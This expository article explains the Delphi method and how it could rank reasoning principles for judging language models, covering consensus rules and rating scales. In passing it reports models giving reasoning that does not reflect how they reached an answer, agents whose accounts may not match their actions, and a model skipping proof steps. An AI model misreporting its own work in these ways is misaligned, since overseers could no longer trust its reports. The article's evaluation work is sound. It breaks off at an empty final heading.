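# Using the Delphi method to rank reasoning principles for evaluating language models, and where anonymous repeated feedback fails

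## What is the Delphi method, and what was it meant to fix?

The Delphi method is a way of asking a group of experts the same questions several times, showing them the group's earlier answers but not who gave them. A facilitator, the person or team running the study, sends out a questionnaire, summarises the replies and sends the questionnaire out again with the summary. The experts, called panellists, can then keep or change their answers. After a few rounds, the facilitator reports a statistic as the group's answer, usually the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the method around 1950.

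The Delphi method could help evaluate language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These systems can write long arguments before answering, and judging those arguments requires standards. A reasoning principle is a general statement of what good reasoning by a model looks like, for example that a model's confidence should match its evidence. It is easy to list dozens of such principles but harder to decide which matter most, because no instrument measures importance and experts must judge it instead. A Delphi study collects their judgements in an orderly way. How much to trust the resulting list depends on how well the method handles the usual weaknesses of groups, which RAND developed it to address.

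### The trouble with committees

In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey, one of the RAND researchers behind the method, divided the information that reaches a decision-maker into three kinds: knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; speculation, which has little or none; and opinion, the broad area in between, where there is some basis for belief but not enough to call it knowledge. A planner with only opinion to go on will usually consult several experts, traditionally by putting them in a room together. A group has at least as much relevant information as any one of its members but, as Dalkey pointed out, it also has at least as much misinformation, so the value of pooling depends on the procedure.

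RAND's papers of the late 1960s describe several problems with group discussion. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, and Dalkey (1967) reported in *Delphi* that, in studies of small groups, success in swaying the others did not correlate significantly with competence in the problem. Much of the talk serves individual or group interests and has little to do with the question; Dalkey called this noise. Members also feel pressure to conform, or at least to compromise. Brown (1968) added in *Delphi Process* that people are unwilling to change an opinion once they have expressed it in public. Someone who speaks early and gets it wrong then has a reason to keep defending the mistake.

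### Four features and the faults they address

RAND's researchers designed the Delphi method to let people exchange views without holding a meeting. Its four defining features are anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer.

Anonymity should reduce the influence of dominant members. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes a procedure in which panellists answer privately and the facilitator passes on their opinions without attributing them to anyone. Panellists therefore can't defer to a famous colleague or give way to the one who talks the most.

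Repeated rounds let panellists change their minds in private, without losing face. Repetition is therefore the natural remedy for the reluctance to retract, although it only works in combination with anonymity. Dalkey's own papers do not link repetition to a separate fault. They count three features, treating the rounds and the feedback between them as one. The two are worth separating because a facilitator can ask people to think again without showing them anything, and only a comparison of rounds with and without feedback can show what the feedback adds.

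Controlled feedback is meant to reduce noise. Panellists see only what the facilitator chooses to send them, normally a summary of the previous round's numbers and sometimes of the panellists' rationales, the written reasons for their answers. This gives the facilitator a good deal of power. In *The Delphi Method*, a collection of papers by practitioners, Linstone and Turoff (1975) list several common reasons why Delphi studies fail. Two of them are that facilitators impose their preconceptions on the panel and that they summarise the group's response badly.

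The statistical group answer should relieve the pressure to conform. The facilitator can compute a median from whatever answers come back, counting every panellist's, so the minority doesn't have to give in as it would on a committee that must agree on a text. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that the procedure makes no particular attempt to reach unanimity and that opinions normally still differ in the final round.

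These last two features are in some tension. A panellist who receives the median of the previous round learns where the majority stands. Feedback that keeps out noise therefore also introduces a subtle form of the pressure to conform that the statistical answer is meant to relieve. We can't tell from the design alone how strong that pressure is.

### How the rounds proceed

Brown explained the procedure with the example of forecasting the world's population in the year 2000. The panel would consist of specialists in sociology, demography and population growth.

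In the first questionnaire, each panellist writes down an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 (most competent) to 4. The facilitator calculates the median estimate and the interquartile range, which is the span of the middle half of the estimates.

Panellists see these figures in the second questionnaire, reconsider their estimates, revise them if they wish, and give their reasons. In Brown's example, the reasons for a low figure included more effective birth control, rising prosperity, and deaths from war and disease. Those for a high figure included medical advances, better agriculture, and resistance to birth control.

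The third questionnaire gives panellists the updated median and range, with a summary of the reasons on both sides, and asks which arguments they find unconvincing and why. Panellists gave some of their reasoning at this stage as numbers, estimating that the death rate would drop from 19 per thousand to between 10 and 17, and the birth rate from 36 per thousand to between 15 and 26.

The fourth questionnaire adds the counter-arguments and describes the majority and minority opinions on those rates. Panellists then give a final estimate and may revise their competence rating. The median of the final estimates is the group's answer.

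Facilitators have varied this scheme widely from the start. In the version that Dalkey called typical in 1967, only panellists whose answers are far from the median, for instance outside the interquartile range, have to justify them. This saves time and brings out unusual arguments. It also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, since a panellist can avoid giving reasons by moving toward the median.

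### The first experiment

In the first application of the Delphi method, RAND researchers asked a panel to take the point of view of a Soviet strategic planner, choose the best system of industrial targets in the United States, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions output by a prescribed amount. Linstone and Turoff note that the alternative would have been a long and costly collection of data, followed by computer models almost too large for the machines of the early 1950s. They add that guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would have dominated the results anyway.

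Seven experts took part and, by Brown's account, answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. After the first questionnaire, the researchers interviewed each expert, asking for the reasoning behind the estimate and a breakdown by industry. After the third, they interviewed the experts again to clear up ambiguities. The experts were therefore anonymous to one another but not to the researchers.

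The estimates of the number of bombs converged considerably, from a ratio of about 100 to 1 between the largest and smallest in the first round to about 3 to 1 in the last. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* gives ranges of 50 to 5,000 bombs at the start and 167 to 360 at the end, which would make the final ratio a little over 2 to 1. It describes the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. RAND's report, dated November 1951, stayed secret for about ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the experiment in a scientific journal and presented the method as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts.

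The estimates narrowed, but nobody could check them against a true figure, and Dalkey conceded that for such questions all one can say is that opinions converge. The experts' choices of targets also remained quite distinct. According to Brown, these choices had only the steel industry in common. The panel therefore came much closer to agreeing on how many bombs the job would take than on what to bomb. This is a warning for anyone using the method on something other than a single number, because the figures a facilitator reports can agree while the experts' reasoning differs. Dalkey thought one of the most valuable results was a by-product, the outline of a model of strategic bombing that researchers later worked out in detail.

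### Convergence, anchoring, majority pressure and dominance

Convergence is a fall in the spread of answers from one round to the next, whatever its cause. Dalkey saw three causes in RAND's exercises: social pressure, panellists rethinking the problem, and information passing between them through the feedback. Linstone and Turoff warn that dropout can also cause it. If the facilitator ignores disagreements, discouraged dissenters leave, and the remaining answers look like a consensus even though nobody has changed their mind.

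Anchoring means a panellist's answer is pulled toward a number they were shown or gave earlier, regardless of any reason for it. Majority pressure means people in the minority are pulled toward the common answer because it is common. Dominance means a panellist influences the group's result more than their knowledge warrants.

These can work together or against each other. Seeing the median gives panellists a number to anchor on and also shows them where most of their colleagues stand, so a panellist who moves toward it may be responding to either. Anchoring can also slow convergence when panellists anchor on their own answers from the previous round.

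### Three uses that are easy to confuse

Linstone and Turoff define Delphi broadly, as a method for structuring a group's communication so that the group as a whole can deal with a complex problem. This definition covers studies with quite different aims, and what counts as success depends on the aim.

When the aim is to estimate a fact, such as a future population or the date of an invention, a true answer exists even if nobody knows it yet. In 1969 Dalkey gave a simple argument for using the median in such cases. If the true number lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and they make up at least half of the group. If the true number lies below the median, the same holds for everyone who answered at or above it. The median is therefore at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. Dalkey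 called this a very weak statement, but it needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

Other panels have to agree on a guideline or a list of priorities. Brown describes an early case from 1966, in which a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had panellists judge nearly a hundred proposed innovations in American education. In the final round, the panellists divided an imaginary five-year budget of ten billion dollars among the proposals. They found the choices difficult, although they knew the field well and made decisions for a living. There was no correct allocation to compare their answers with.

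A Delphi study can also aim to map disagreement over a policy. Turoff developed a variant for this, the policy Delphi, which collects the options and the arguments for and against each. Convergence may even be a drawback in such a study, because a position that disappears between rounds is missing from the map.

To rank reasoning principles, panellists would judge the relative importance of, say, a model matching its confidence to its evidence and considering objections. A median importance of 7 out of 9 doesn't estimate any quantity that someone could later look up, so Dalkey's argument for the median doesn't apply, because it needs a true value somewhere on the scale. In the 1969 report, Dalkey left open whether factual statements and value judgements differ in any basic way, but noted that value judgements tend to be much vaguer and that the experimental results concerned factual material.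 Good results with factual questions are therefore at most indirect evidence for a ranking of principles. The quality of those results is also disputed. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

The word "consensus" has added to the confusion because it has been used in two senses. RAND's early papers sometimes used "computed consensus" for a figure that a facilitator can always calculate, however far apart the panellists remain. In a panel that writes guidelines, consensus means that enough panellists agree on an item, which may not happen.

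The Delphi method has since come to be used mainly in medicine. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, found that 12,883 English-language journal articles on Delphi, or 65% of the total, were in medical journals. Science and technology journals and social science journals each had about 15%. The paper opens with a definition that fits this newer use, describing a process that serves "to explore the existence of consensus among experts" without mentioning forecasts. *The Rise of Consensus*, a 2026 survey of the Medline database that covers consensus statements and guidelines as well as Delphi studies, found continued growth, with 3,955 publications for 2025, 11% more than the year before.

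Anyone planning a Delphi on reasoning principles would thus find most of the published examples in medicine. But Khodyakov and colleagues conclude that social scientists and technologists still lead work on the method itself, and they call for the disciplines to collaborate more on guidance and standards.

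## Which reasoning principles would the panel rank, and who has tried?

The best starting point for a ranking is a list of 37 principles that three researchers compiled in 2023 and put to seven experts. The researchers suggested a Delphi study as a next step, but nobody appears to have published one. Anyone who ran one now would have to fix and update the list first.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

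Developers usually report a model's reasoning ability as the share of test questions it answers correctly, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. This score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that as many as 51.8% of correct answers on one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems had invalid reasoning behind them. Sometimes the model guesses the answer from the question and writes steps that don't support it. It may also remember the answer from its training data, or pick it by association. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about where someone would go to find people, for which a model can choose "populated areas" just because "people" and "populated" are related words.

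Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in reasoning quality. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, compared nine small open-weight models. Two of them each solved 63.6% of the problems on a mathematics test but scored 16.5 points apart on a 100-point scale of reasoning quality. Another language model assigned the quality scores using a written rubric. When ten people scored a sample of the same reasoning on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of that model's scores 78% of the time.

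A judge, whether a person or a model, needs a statement of what counts as a flaw. The judge's instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for instance, list random guessing, skipped steps, logical errors and arithmetic errors, and require a verdict of "flawed" even when the final answer is right. This is already a short list of reasoning principles, but it was written for mathematics and did not need to show which flaw matters most.

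Other questions have no answer key, such as how a city should share out a limited budget. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that results in mathematics and coding can't fully show how well models reason about problems like this, where a good decision has to reconcile different perspectives. Flechtner also argues that scoring a discussion for respectfulness, justification and engagement isn't enough, and turns instead to the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure of group reasoning that political scientists have validated in citizens' assemblies. A panel's list of principles would contain qualities like justification and engagement, so a model could do well on every principle the panel endorsed and still reason poorly about a contested question.

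### The 37 principles and their survey

Hebenstreit, Praas and Samwald (2023), in *A collection of principles for guiding and evaluating large language models*, drew on six literatures: structured reasoning in language models, self-evaluation by models, explainability, AI safety and security, human critical thinking, and ethical and regulatory guidelines. They extracted 220 principles from 30 documents and condensed them to 37 over several revisions. The table shows how many principles they collected and kept in each category and, in the last column, how many reached the highest possible median in their survey of experts.

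| Category | Collected | Kept | Kept, with a median of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and perspectives | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 40 | 9 | 4 |
| Information and evidence | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Ethics | 79 | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness and security | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Utility | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Implications | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| General | 12 | 0 | – |
| Total | 220 | 37 | 15 |

The ethics category shrank the most, from 79 principles to 6, while reasoning went from 40 to 9. Ethics fell from more than a third of the collected material to about a sixth of the final list. This may just mean that ethics guidelines repeat one another, but Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the final set from their own judgements of relevance. A facilitator who adopted the list would inherit those judgements before any panellist had voted, a mild case of the imposed preconceptions Linstone and Turoff warned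 about.

Most of the principles are short and general, such as "The response considers all relevant viewpoints" and "Concepts in the response are used unambiguously and consistently". The principle "Statements in the response are made with appropriate levels of confidence or probability" expresses the idea that a model's confidence should match its evidence.

To check the list, Hebenstreit and colleagues invited 66 experts to fill out an anonymous survey, telling them it would take five minutes. They found most of the experts through recent papers on language model reasoning, language model evaluation or AI ethics. Seven (about 11%) filled out the survey, six from academia and one from industry. The researchers asked them to imagine evaluating a model's response in a critical field such as medicine, scientific research or law, and to rate the importance of each principle from 1 (not important)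 to 5 (very important).

The experts rated nearly all the principles highly. Fifteen had a median of 5, another 21 had a median of 4, and only one, the principle against plagiarism, had a median of 3. Only one principle, that the response "appropriately addresses the request", got the top rating from all seven experts. But the experts disagreed sharply about some principles. In the full results that Hebenstreit and colleagues published, ratings ranged from 1 to 5 for three principles: that the response should not be needlessly evasive, that it should offer new information or insights, and that it should state causal relationships clearly. The principle about confidence had a median of 4, but at least one expert gave it a 2.

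These results are too limited to serve as a ranking. With seven respondents, the median is the fourth-highest rating, and adding or removing one enthusiast can change it. Fifteen principles also tie for first place, so a Delphi study would need some way to separate them. When one expert rates a principle 1 and another rates it 5, a single survey can't show whether they disagree about reasoning or interpreted the principle's wording differently. Exchanging rationales between rounds could at least clear that up.

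Hebenstreit and colleagues called the survey a starting point and proposed continuing with a multi-round Delphi study or an open online platform where people could create, rate and update principles. Samwald (2024) repeated both suggestions in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### Problems with ranking the list as it stands

Several of the 37 principles bundle different qualities together. The clearest case is "The response is plausible, logically valid, sound, consistent and coherent", which had a median of 5 and no rating below 4. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound only if the premises are also true. "All fish can fly, a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid and consistent, but neither sound nor plausible. Lee and Hockenmaier also separate validity from coherence. They call a step coherent if earlier steps supply whatever it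 relies on. If a model writes "next, we add 42 to 16" without having explained where the 42 came from, the step is incoherent, even if the 42 follows from the question and the sum is right. A panellist who rates the whole bundle 5 may care about only one of the five qualities, and the facilitator can't tell which.

Other principles overlap. The list has separate principles for addressing the request appropriately and for being helpful, though it is hard to see how a response could do the first without the second. Freedom from fallacies overlaps with logical validity. The principle that references should contain the expected evidence is close to a special case of the one against misrepresenting information.

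Some evidence suggests that such overlaps occur in practice. Pathak and colleagues had their judge score reasoning for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Scores for the first three correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Perhaps the three qualities do go together in those models, or perhaps all three scores reflected one overall impression. Lee and Hockenmaier maintain that their own, similar criteria are defined independently, and a step can certainly be valid but useless. Whatever its cause, the overlap is a problem for a ranking. If panellists divide a fixed number of points among the items, near-duplicates split the support that a single item would have attracted. If they rate each item separately, one concern can take several of the top places.

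The wording also makes agreement too easy. Eight of the 37 principles contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", which panellists can endorse while interpreting them differently. Two panellists could both give the principle about appropriate confidence a 5 while disagreeing about whether a model should mention a 2% chance that it is wrong.

The most serious problem with using the 2023 list to rank *reasoning* principles is that the list is about responses. Some items, such as good formatting, have little to do with reasoning, and the list misses features that are visible only in the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label two such features in 9,831 traces in which three models judged moral conflicts. In "early commitment", the model takes a side in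 the first third of its analysis, before it has considered both parties in a balanced way. In "verification", it tests its own reasoning, for example by constructing the best case for the other side. Verification counts as strong only if it could plausibly have changed the verdict. The 2023 list would not separate two models that gave identical responses, even if only one of them had committed early.

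The same study had to leave out OpenAI's o3-mini because the company did not expose that model's traces. A panel might therefore give a high rank to a principle about traces that outsiders can't apply to some of the models they want to evaluate.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 would add

A facilitator could rebuild the reasoning part of the list around Lee and Hockenmaier's four criteria, which apply to each step of a trace. A step is grounded if it is true to the question and any documents supplied with it, and valid if it contains no error of inference or calculation. Coherence concerns how the step relates to earlier ones, and utility means that it helps to reach the correct answer. Utility is hard to apply to a question without a correct answer, so this scheme suits mathematics better than policy. *RAudit* (2026) also checks traces for logical validity and support by evidence, but adds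 "causal alignment", meaning that the reasoning fits the kind of causal question at issue.

#### Does the written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

A reasoning trace can be flawless and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. To test this, they propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If it usually doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model computed the answer. Faithfulness is separate from validity, since a faithful trace may contain a bad argument.

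Researchers disagree about how much weight to give this principle. In earlier experiments that Nwadike and colleagues review, researchers paraphrased a model's reasoning trace, cut it short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. Critics reply that many such tests are too strict, because they require the trace to mention everything that influenced the answer. A hint can affect the answer through the trace without appearing in it. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it, rather than give up on traces because it is imperfect. A panellist who thinks traces mostly have little to do with how a model reaches its answer might disagree, and would have reason to give a low rating to every principle that depends on reading them.

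Hebenstreit and colleagues mentioned faithfulness as a concern of explainability research but did not include it in their 37 principles. A facilitator who added it would have to define it carefully. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many researchers use "faithfulness" to mean logical consistency with the question and the previous steps, while others use it to mean an accurate account of the model's internal process. Panellists with different definitions in mind could agree on a rating by accident.

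#### Repeated tries and long tasks

All 37 principles apply to a single response, yet the same model can reason well on one try and badly on the next. Pathak and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 16 times and sorted the attempts by the model's confidence, which they estimated from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. When they narrowed the sample from the most confident half of the attempts to the most confident tenth, the average quality of the reasoning rose from 72.2 to 79.9 for one small model but fell from 81.5 to 69.7 for another, Phi-4-Reasoning. An updated list would need a principle about consistency across attempts, and perhaps another about whether confidence goes with better reasoning.

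The list fits agents even less well. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and the list's only principle about tools is that the response should use them correctly. Hebenstreit and colleagues expected to add concerns as models became more autonomous, and Samwald thought this would probably be necessary soon. In a long task, one wrong intermediate step can spoil everything that follows. Nwadike and colleagues suggest replaying an agent's log of tool calls to check that what it claimed along the way matches what it did. A good candidate principle for the panel would be that an agent's account of its work should match the record of its actions.

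#### Proofs that a computer can check

One principle on the 2023 list, that formal reasoning should be correct, had a median of 5. For mathematics written in a formal language, a proof checker can now determine whether a model meets it by verifying every step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used such a checker to count errors in proofs that models wrote in a formal language new to them. Claude Opus 4.5 made an error in 3.9% of its steps, Gemini 3.1 in 5.7% and GPT-5.2 in 7.6%. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Most of the models in the study tended to write an incomplete proof rather than none. Half of the 200 proofs by an older model, DeepSeek-V3, contained comments with words such as "skip", "omit" or "brevity".

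Outside formal languages, checking is much less reliable. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, an arithmetic check and a judge together caught fewer than half of the flawed steps in correct answers. Reliability also depends on the quality being judged. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model judge with experts on 120 responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.87 for factual correctness and 0.83 for logical consistency, but only 0.62 for the structure of the reasoning.

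The panel is still useful in mathematics, even with a proof checker, because the checker can show that a proof is correct but not how much correctness should count against, say, a reader's ability to follow the argument. The panel's judgement matters most for the principles that no program can check, which are also the ones that judges find hardest to score consistently. Nwadike and colleagues accept judging by rubric where no mechanical check exists, but want researchers to treat it as weaker evidence.

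### Panels that have set criteria in medicine

Medical researchers have gone further than AI researchers in using panels to set standards for language models. Their reason is practical, because a review by Yang (2026) found that methods for evaluating these models in health care are not standardised enough. But most of their panels addressed how to report a study, not how to judge a model's reasoning.

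For *Guidelines for Reporting Studies on Large Language Models in Radiology*, Kottlors, Iuga and colleagues (2026) drew possible items from 57 published studies and then ran a Delphi study with 20 experts. The panel agreed on a checklist of 32 items in six categories, including prompting, performance metrics, and ethics and data transparency.

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, in which 54 panellists completed two rounds. An item passed if at least 75% of them voted to keep it, with or without changes. All 39 draft items passed in the first round. The second round covered nine new items and four revised ones, which also all passed. The final checklist has 44 items. Such a panel is useful for improving the wording and filling gaps, but this one did not reject any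 items. In both this study and the 2023 survey, experts could approve every item and approved nearly all of them, which makes the list longer but doesn't rank the items.

Outside medicine, *Core principles of responsible generative AI usage in research* (Knöchel, Schweizer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer in form. After three rounds, its 16 experts agreed on eight principles in a fixed order, starting with regulations and data security. But these principles are for researchers who use AI, not for the AI's own reasoning.

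The panel closest to this question set criteria for judging a model's clinical advice in intensive care (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026, *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*). Its 58 members reviewed a draft in writing, and 42 of them then voted anonymously during online meetings. There was only one round of voting, so this was not a Delphi study. The panel approved six domains: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. Within these it kept 21 of 24 more specific criteria, including correct clinical reasoning and openness about uncertainty. The voters were unanimous only on accurate content.

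A criterion needed votes from 70% of the panel, which in practice meant 30 people. Next-step planning (29 votes), mechanistic understanding (28) and alternative options (27) fell short. Yeh and colleagues explain that mechanistic understanding overlapped with correct clinical reasoning and, although valuable for teaching, seemed less essential to clinicians who need a recommendation they can act on. AI safety researchers might well have voted the other way, since they often care a great deal about why a model gave the answer it did.

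## How is a ranking Delphi run, and when does it count as consensus?

A ranking-type Delphi is the usual way to have a panel rank items by importance. Schmidt (1997) set out its steps and statistics because earlier studies in information systems research lacked a definitive method and statistical support for their conclusions. *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool* (Okoli and Pawlowski, 2004) developed these steps into detailed instructions, using a study of the factors that help e-commerce spread in sub-Saharan Africa as an example. Because the example is written as a proposal, it explains how to run such a study but doesn't show how well one works.

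### From suggestions to a ranked list

A study of reasoning principles using this approach would begin with an open question asking each panellist to list at least six qualities that good reasoning by a language model should have, and to explain in two or three sentences why each matters. Many facilitators skip this step and take their items from the literature. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) cites a review of nursing education research in which 48% of the studies did so, and notes that this can miss ideas that experts have but nobody has published. A reasonable compromise would be to show panellists the 37 principles that Hebenstreit and colleagues compiled and ask what is missing. Panellists could then add principles about reasoning traces and agents, which the 2023 list lacks.

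The facilitator next removes duplicates and chooses one term for each idea. Panellists may disagree with these choices, for example if the facilitator merges "is helpful" with "addresses the request" as the same quality. Okoli and Pawlowski therefore send the merged list back to the panel with a short explanation of every item and a copy of each panellist's original answers, so that panellists can correct misreadings. They quote Schmidt's view that without this check there is "no basis to claim that a valid, consolidated list has been produced". This would also be the time to split any principle on the 2023 list that combines several qualities.

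In most Delphi studies, panellists then rate the items over several rounds. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, in which specialists in the Delphi method decided what reports of Delphi studies should include. The specialists rated 65 possible items from 1 (very unimportant) to 7 (very important). In the second round, they saw each item's mean rating and standard deviation, the share of panellists who had rated it 6 or 7, a summary of the written arguments, and their own previous rating. The facilitators reworded some items in response to comments and highlighted the changes. From the second round on, they dropped any item that fewer than half of the panellists rated 6 or 7.

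Okoli and Pawlowski narrow the list by having each panellist tick at least ten items, shown in random order, instead of rating them. An item stays if more than half of the panel ticked it, and the aim is to keep no more than 20 to 23 items. A facilitator should work out beforehand how many items such a rule can keep. If every panellist ticks exactly ten, at most 19 items can stay, however long the list is, because each needs ticks from more than half of the panel. If the ticks are scattered over all 37 principles, hardly any may remain.

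Panellists now start ranking, putting the remaining items in order from first to last and explaining their choices in comments. The facilitator averages the ranks and calculates how closely the rankings agree. In the next round, panellists see the items in order of mean rank. For each item, they also see the rank they gave it, a description of the panel's agreement, such as "weak", and a paragraph summarising the other panellists' reasons. Then they rank the items again. Okoli and Pawlowski would stop when agreement is strong enough or when the mean ranks no longer differ significantly between two rounds. Otherwise they would stop after the third ranking round, unless enough panellists were willing to continue.

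Each panellist would complete up to six 15-minute questionnaires over one to three months. Okoli and Pawlowski recommend panels of 10 to 18 people and would run four, one each for academics, practitioners, government officials and staff of non-governmental organisations. People with similar backgrounds reach agreement more easily, and separate panels let researchers compare the groups' priorities. A study of reasoning principles could separate academic researchers from developers at AI companies in the same way. Strong agreement within each panel would then partly reflect the facilitator's decision to group similar people together.

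### Rating, ranking and choosing

Ranking gets harder quickly as a list grows, because ranking 37 principles means implicitly comparing 666 pairs, while ranking 20 means comparing only 190. Rating is easier because panellists can consider one item at a time. Niederberger and colleagues chose ratings partly for this reason, citing an experiment in which people answered rating questions faster and with less mental effort than ranking questions.

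The drawback is that ratings bunch at the top. A panellist can give every principle a 5, so nothing forces a choice between them. People also propose only principles they consider important, so it is unsurprising that nearly all the principles in the 2023 survey got high ratings. A facilitator could still sort them by mean rating, but differences as small as that between 4.4 and 4.5 would then determine the order.

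Adding points to the scale doesn't necessarily help. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked 87 patients awaiting a knee replacement to rate 19 treatment goals on three scales. They then counted the goals that at least 75% of patients put in the top category.

| Scale | What counted as the top category | Goals above 75% | Goals above 90% |
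|---|---|---|---|
| Three points | "Main goal" | 14 | 4 |
| Five points | "Very important" | 6 | 0 |
| Nine points | 7, 8 or 9 | 15 | 11 |

The same patients rated the same goals in all three cases. 84% of them called better physical function a main goal and 91% gave it at least a 7, but only 64% called it very important. The nine-point scale produced the most agreement because its top category covered a third of the scale. Patients didn't see one another's answers, so group pressure can't explain the differences. Experts might use the scales differently from patients, but a facilitator who counts 7, 8 and 9 together loses the distinctions that a nine-point scale is supposed to provide.

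A full ranking forces panellists to choose between principles, but it records only their order. If a panellist considers the first four principles indispensable and the fifth a nice extra, the ranks 1 to 5 don't show the gap. Panellists also can't use a ranking to say that every principle on the list is essential, or that none is. They probably have firm views about the top and bottom of a list of 20 but may order the middle almost at random.

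Choosing a top few takes less effort, and it concentrates on the part of the list that people are likely to use. *The core outcome set for studies on feminizing genital gender-affirming surgery* describes a Delphi study that partly took this approach. In the first round, participants rated the importance of 39 outcomes. In the second, to encourage prioritisation, the researchers asked them how strongly they agreed that each outcome should be one of the ten that studies always measure. This wording reminds participants that places are limited. But they rated each outcome separately on a five-point scale, so they could strongly agree that 20 outcomes belonged in the ten. Only a questionnaire that accepts no more than ten selections would prevent this.

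Best-worst choices are a compromise between rating and ranking. The panellist sees a small set of items, say four principles, and picks the most and least important. This repeats with different sets until every principle has appeared several times. Each pair of choices settles five of the six possible comparisons among four items, all but which of the middle two is more important. The simplest score for a principle is the number of times panellists picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. This separates the principles without anyone having to keep 20 of them in mind. But the questionnaire is longer than a single ranking, and the scores, like ranks, are relative, so a principle can come last and still be excellent.

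### The consensus rule can decide the result

After collecting the ratings, the facilitator needs a consensus rule, a numerical test of whether the panel agrees on an item. Suppose 20 panellists rate the principle that a model's confidence should match its evidence. Nine give it a 5, nine give it a 4, one gives it a 3 and one gives it a 1. The median is 4. The table shows the results of applying four plausible rules to these ratings.

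| Consensus rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of ratings are within one point of the median | 95% | Consensus |
| At least 75% of ratings are 4 or 5 | 90% | Consensus |
| The interquartile range is at most 1 | 1 | Consensus |
| More than half of the ratings are exactly on the median | 45% | No consensus |

The rules give different results because they measure different things. The 75% rule tests whether panellists agree that the principle is important. The interquartile range tests whether the middle half of the ratings are close together anywhere on the scale, so a principle that everyone rated 2 would also pass. It also ignores extreme ratings, so two more panellists could have switched from 4 to 1 without changing it. The requirement of a majority on the median counts 4 and 5 as different opinions, which may be too strict for a scale on which many people use the two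 almost interchangeably.

Giannarou and Zervas don't consider any single measure a good proxy for consensus and recommend using three together: the interquartile range, the standard deviation, and whether 51% of the panel chose the "highly important" category. If only a 5 counts as highly important, the example fails the last test because only 45% of the panel gave that rating. Combining measures is sensible, but it also gives the facilitator more thresholds to choose. A second condition can also be redundant. *A core outcome set for the wellbeing of healthcare professionals* reports a rule that required more than 85% of respondents to rate an item 7, 8 or 9 and fewer than 15% to rate it 1, 2 or 3, but any item that meets the first condition also meets the second.

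Studies use many rules for consensus. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 Delphi studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of panellists in agreement. The thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%, and the most common were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). In 12% of the studies, it was unclear how the researchers had calculated the percentage, for instance which points on the scale counted as agreement. Only 36% of the studies reported setting the rule in advance, and 61% did not report when it was set. Reporting is probably worse across the field as a whole, because the review excluded 194 publications that did not make clear how they determined consensus or whether they described a Delphi study at all.

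The definition of consensus can greatly change how much agreement a Delphi study reports. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, reanalysed several sets of Delphi data using 25 definitions from the literature. MacFarlane and Zierhut report that the share of items reaching consensus ranged from 0% to 84% across these definitions. A facilitator who picks the definition after seeing the ratings can therefore make agreement look high or low, even without meaning to mislead.

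Setting the rule in advance prevents this, but doesn't make the threshold any less arbitrary. Niederberger and colleagues had decided that an item needed a 6 or 7 from at least 75% of the panel, and 38 of their 65 items passed. Another five scored between 70% and 74%. A threshold of 70%, which is more common in health research, would have let in at least four of these. Niederberger and colleagues suggest a graded result as an alternative, with items above 75% counting as necessary and those between 60% and 75% as desirable. For reasoning principles, this would be more informative than a list of those that passed, since readers could see which ones only just missed.

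### Measuring agreement between rankings

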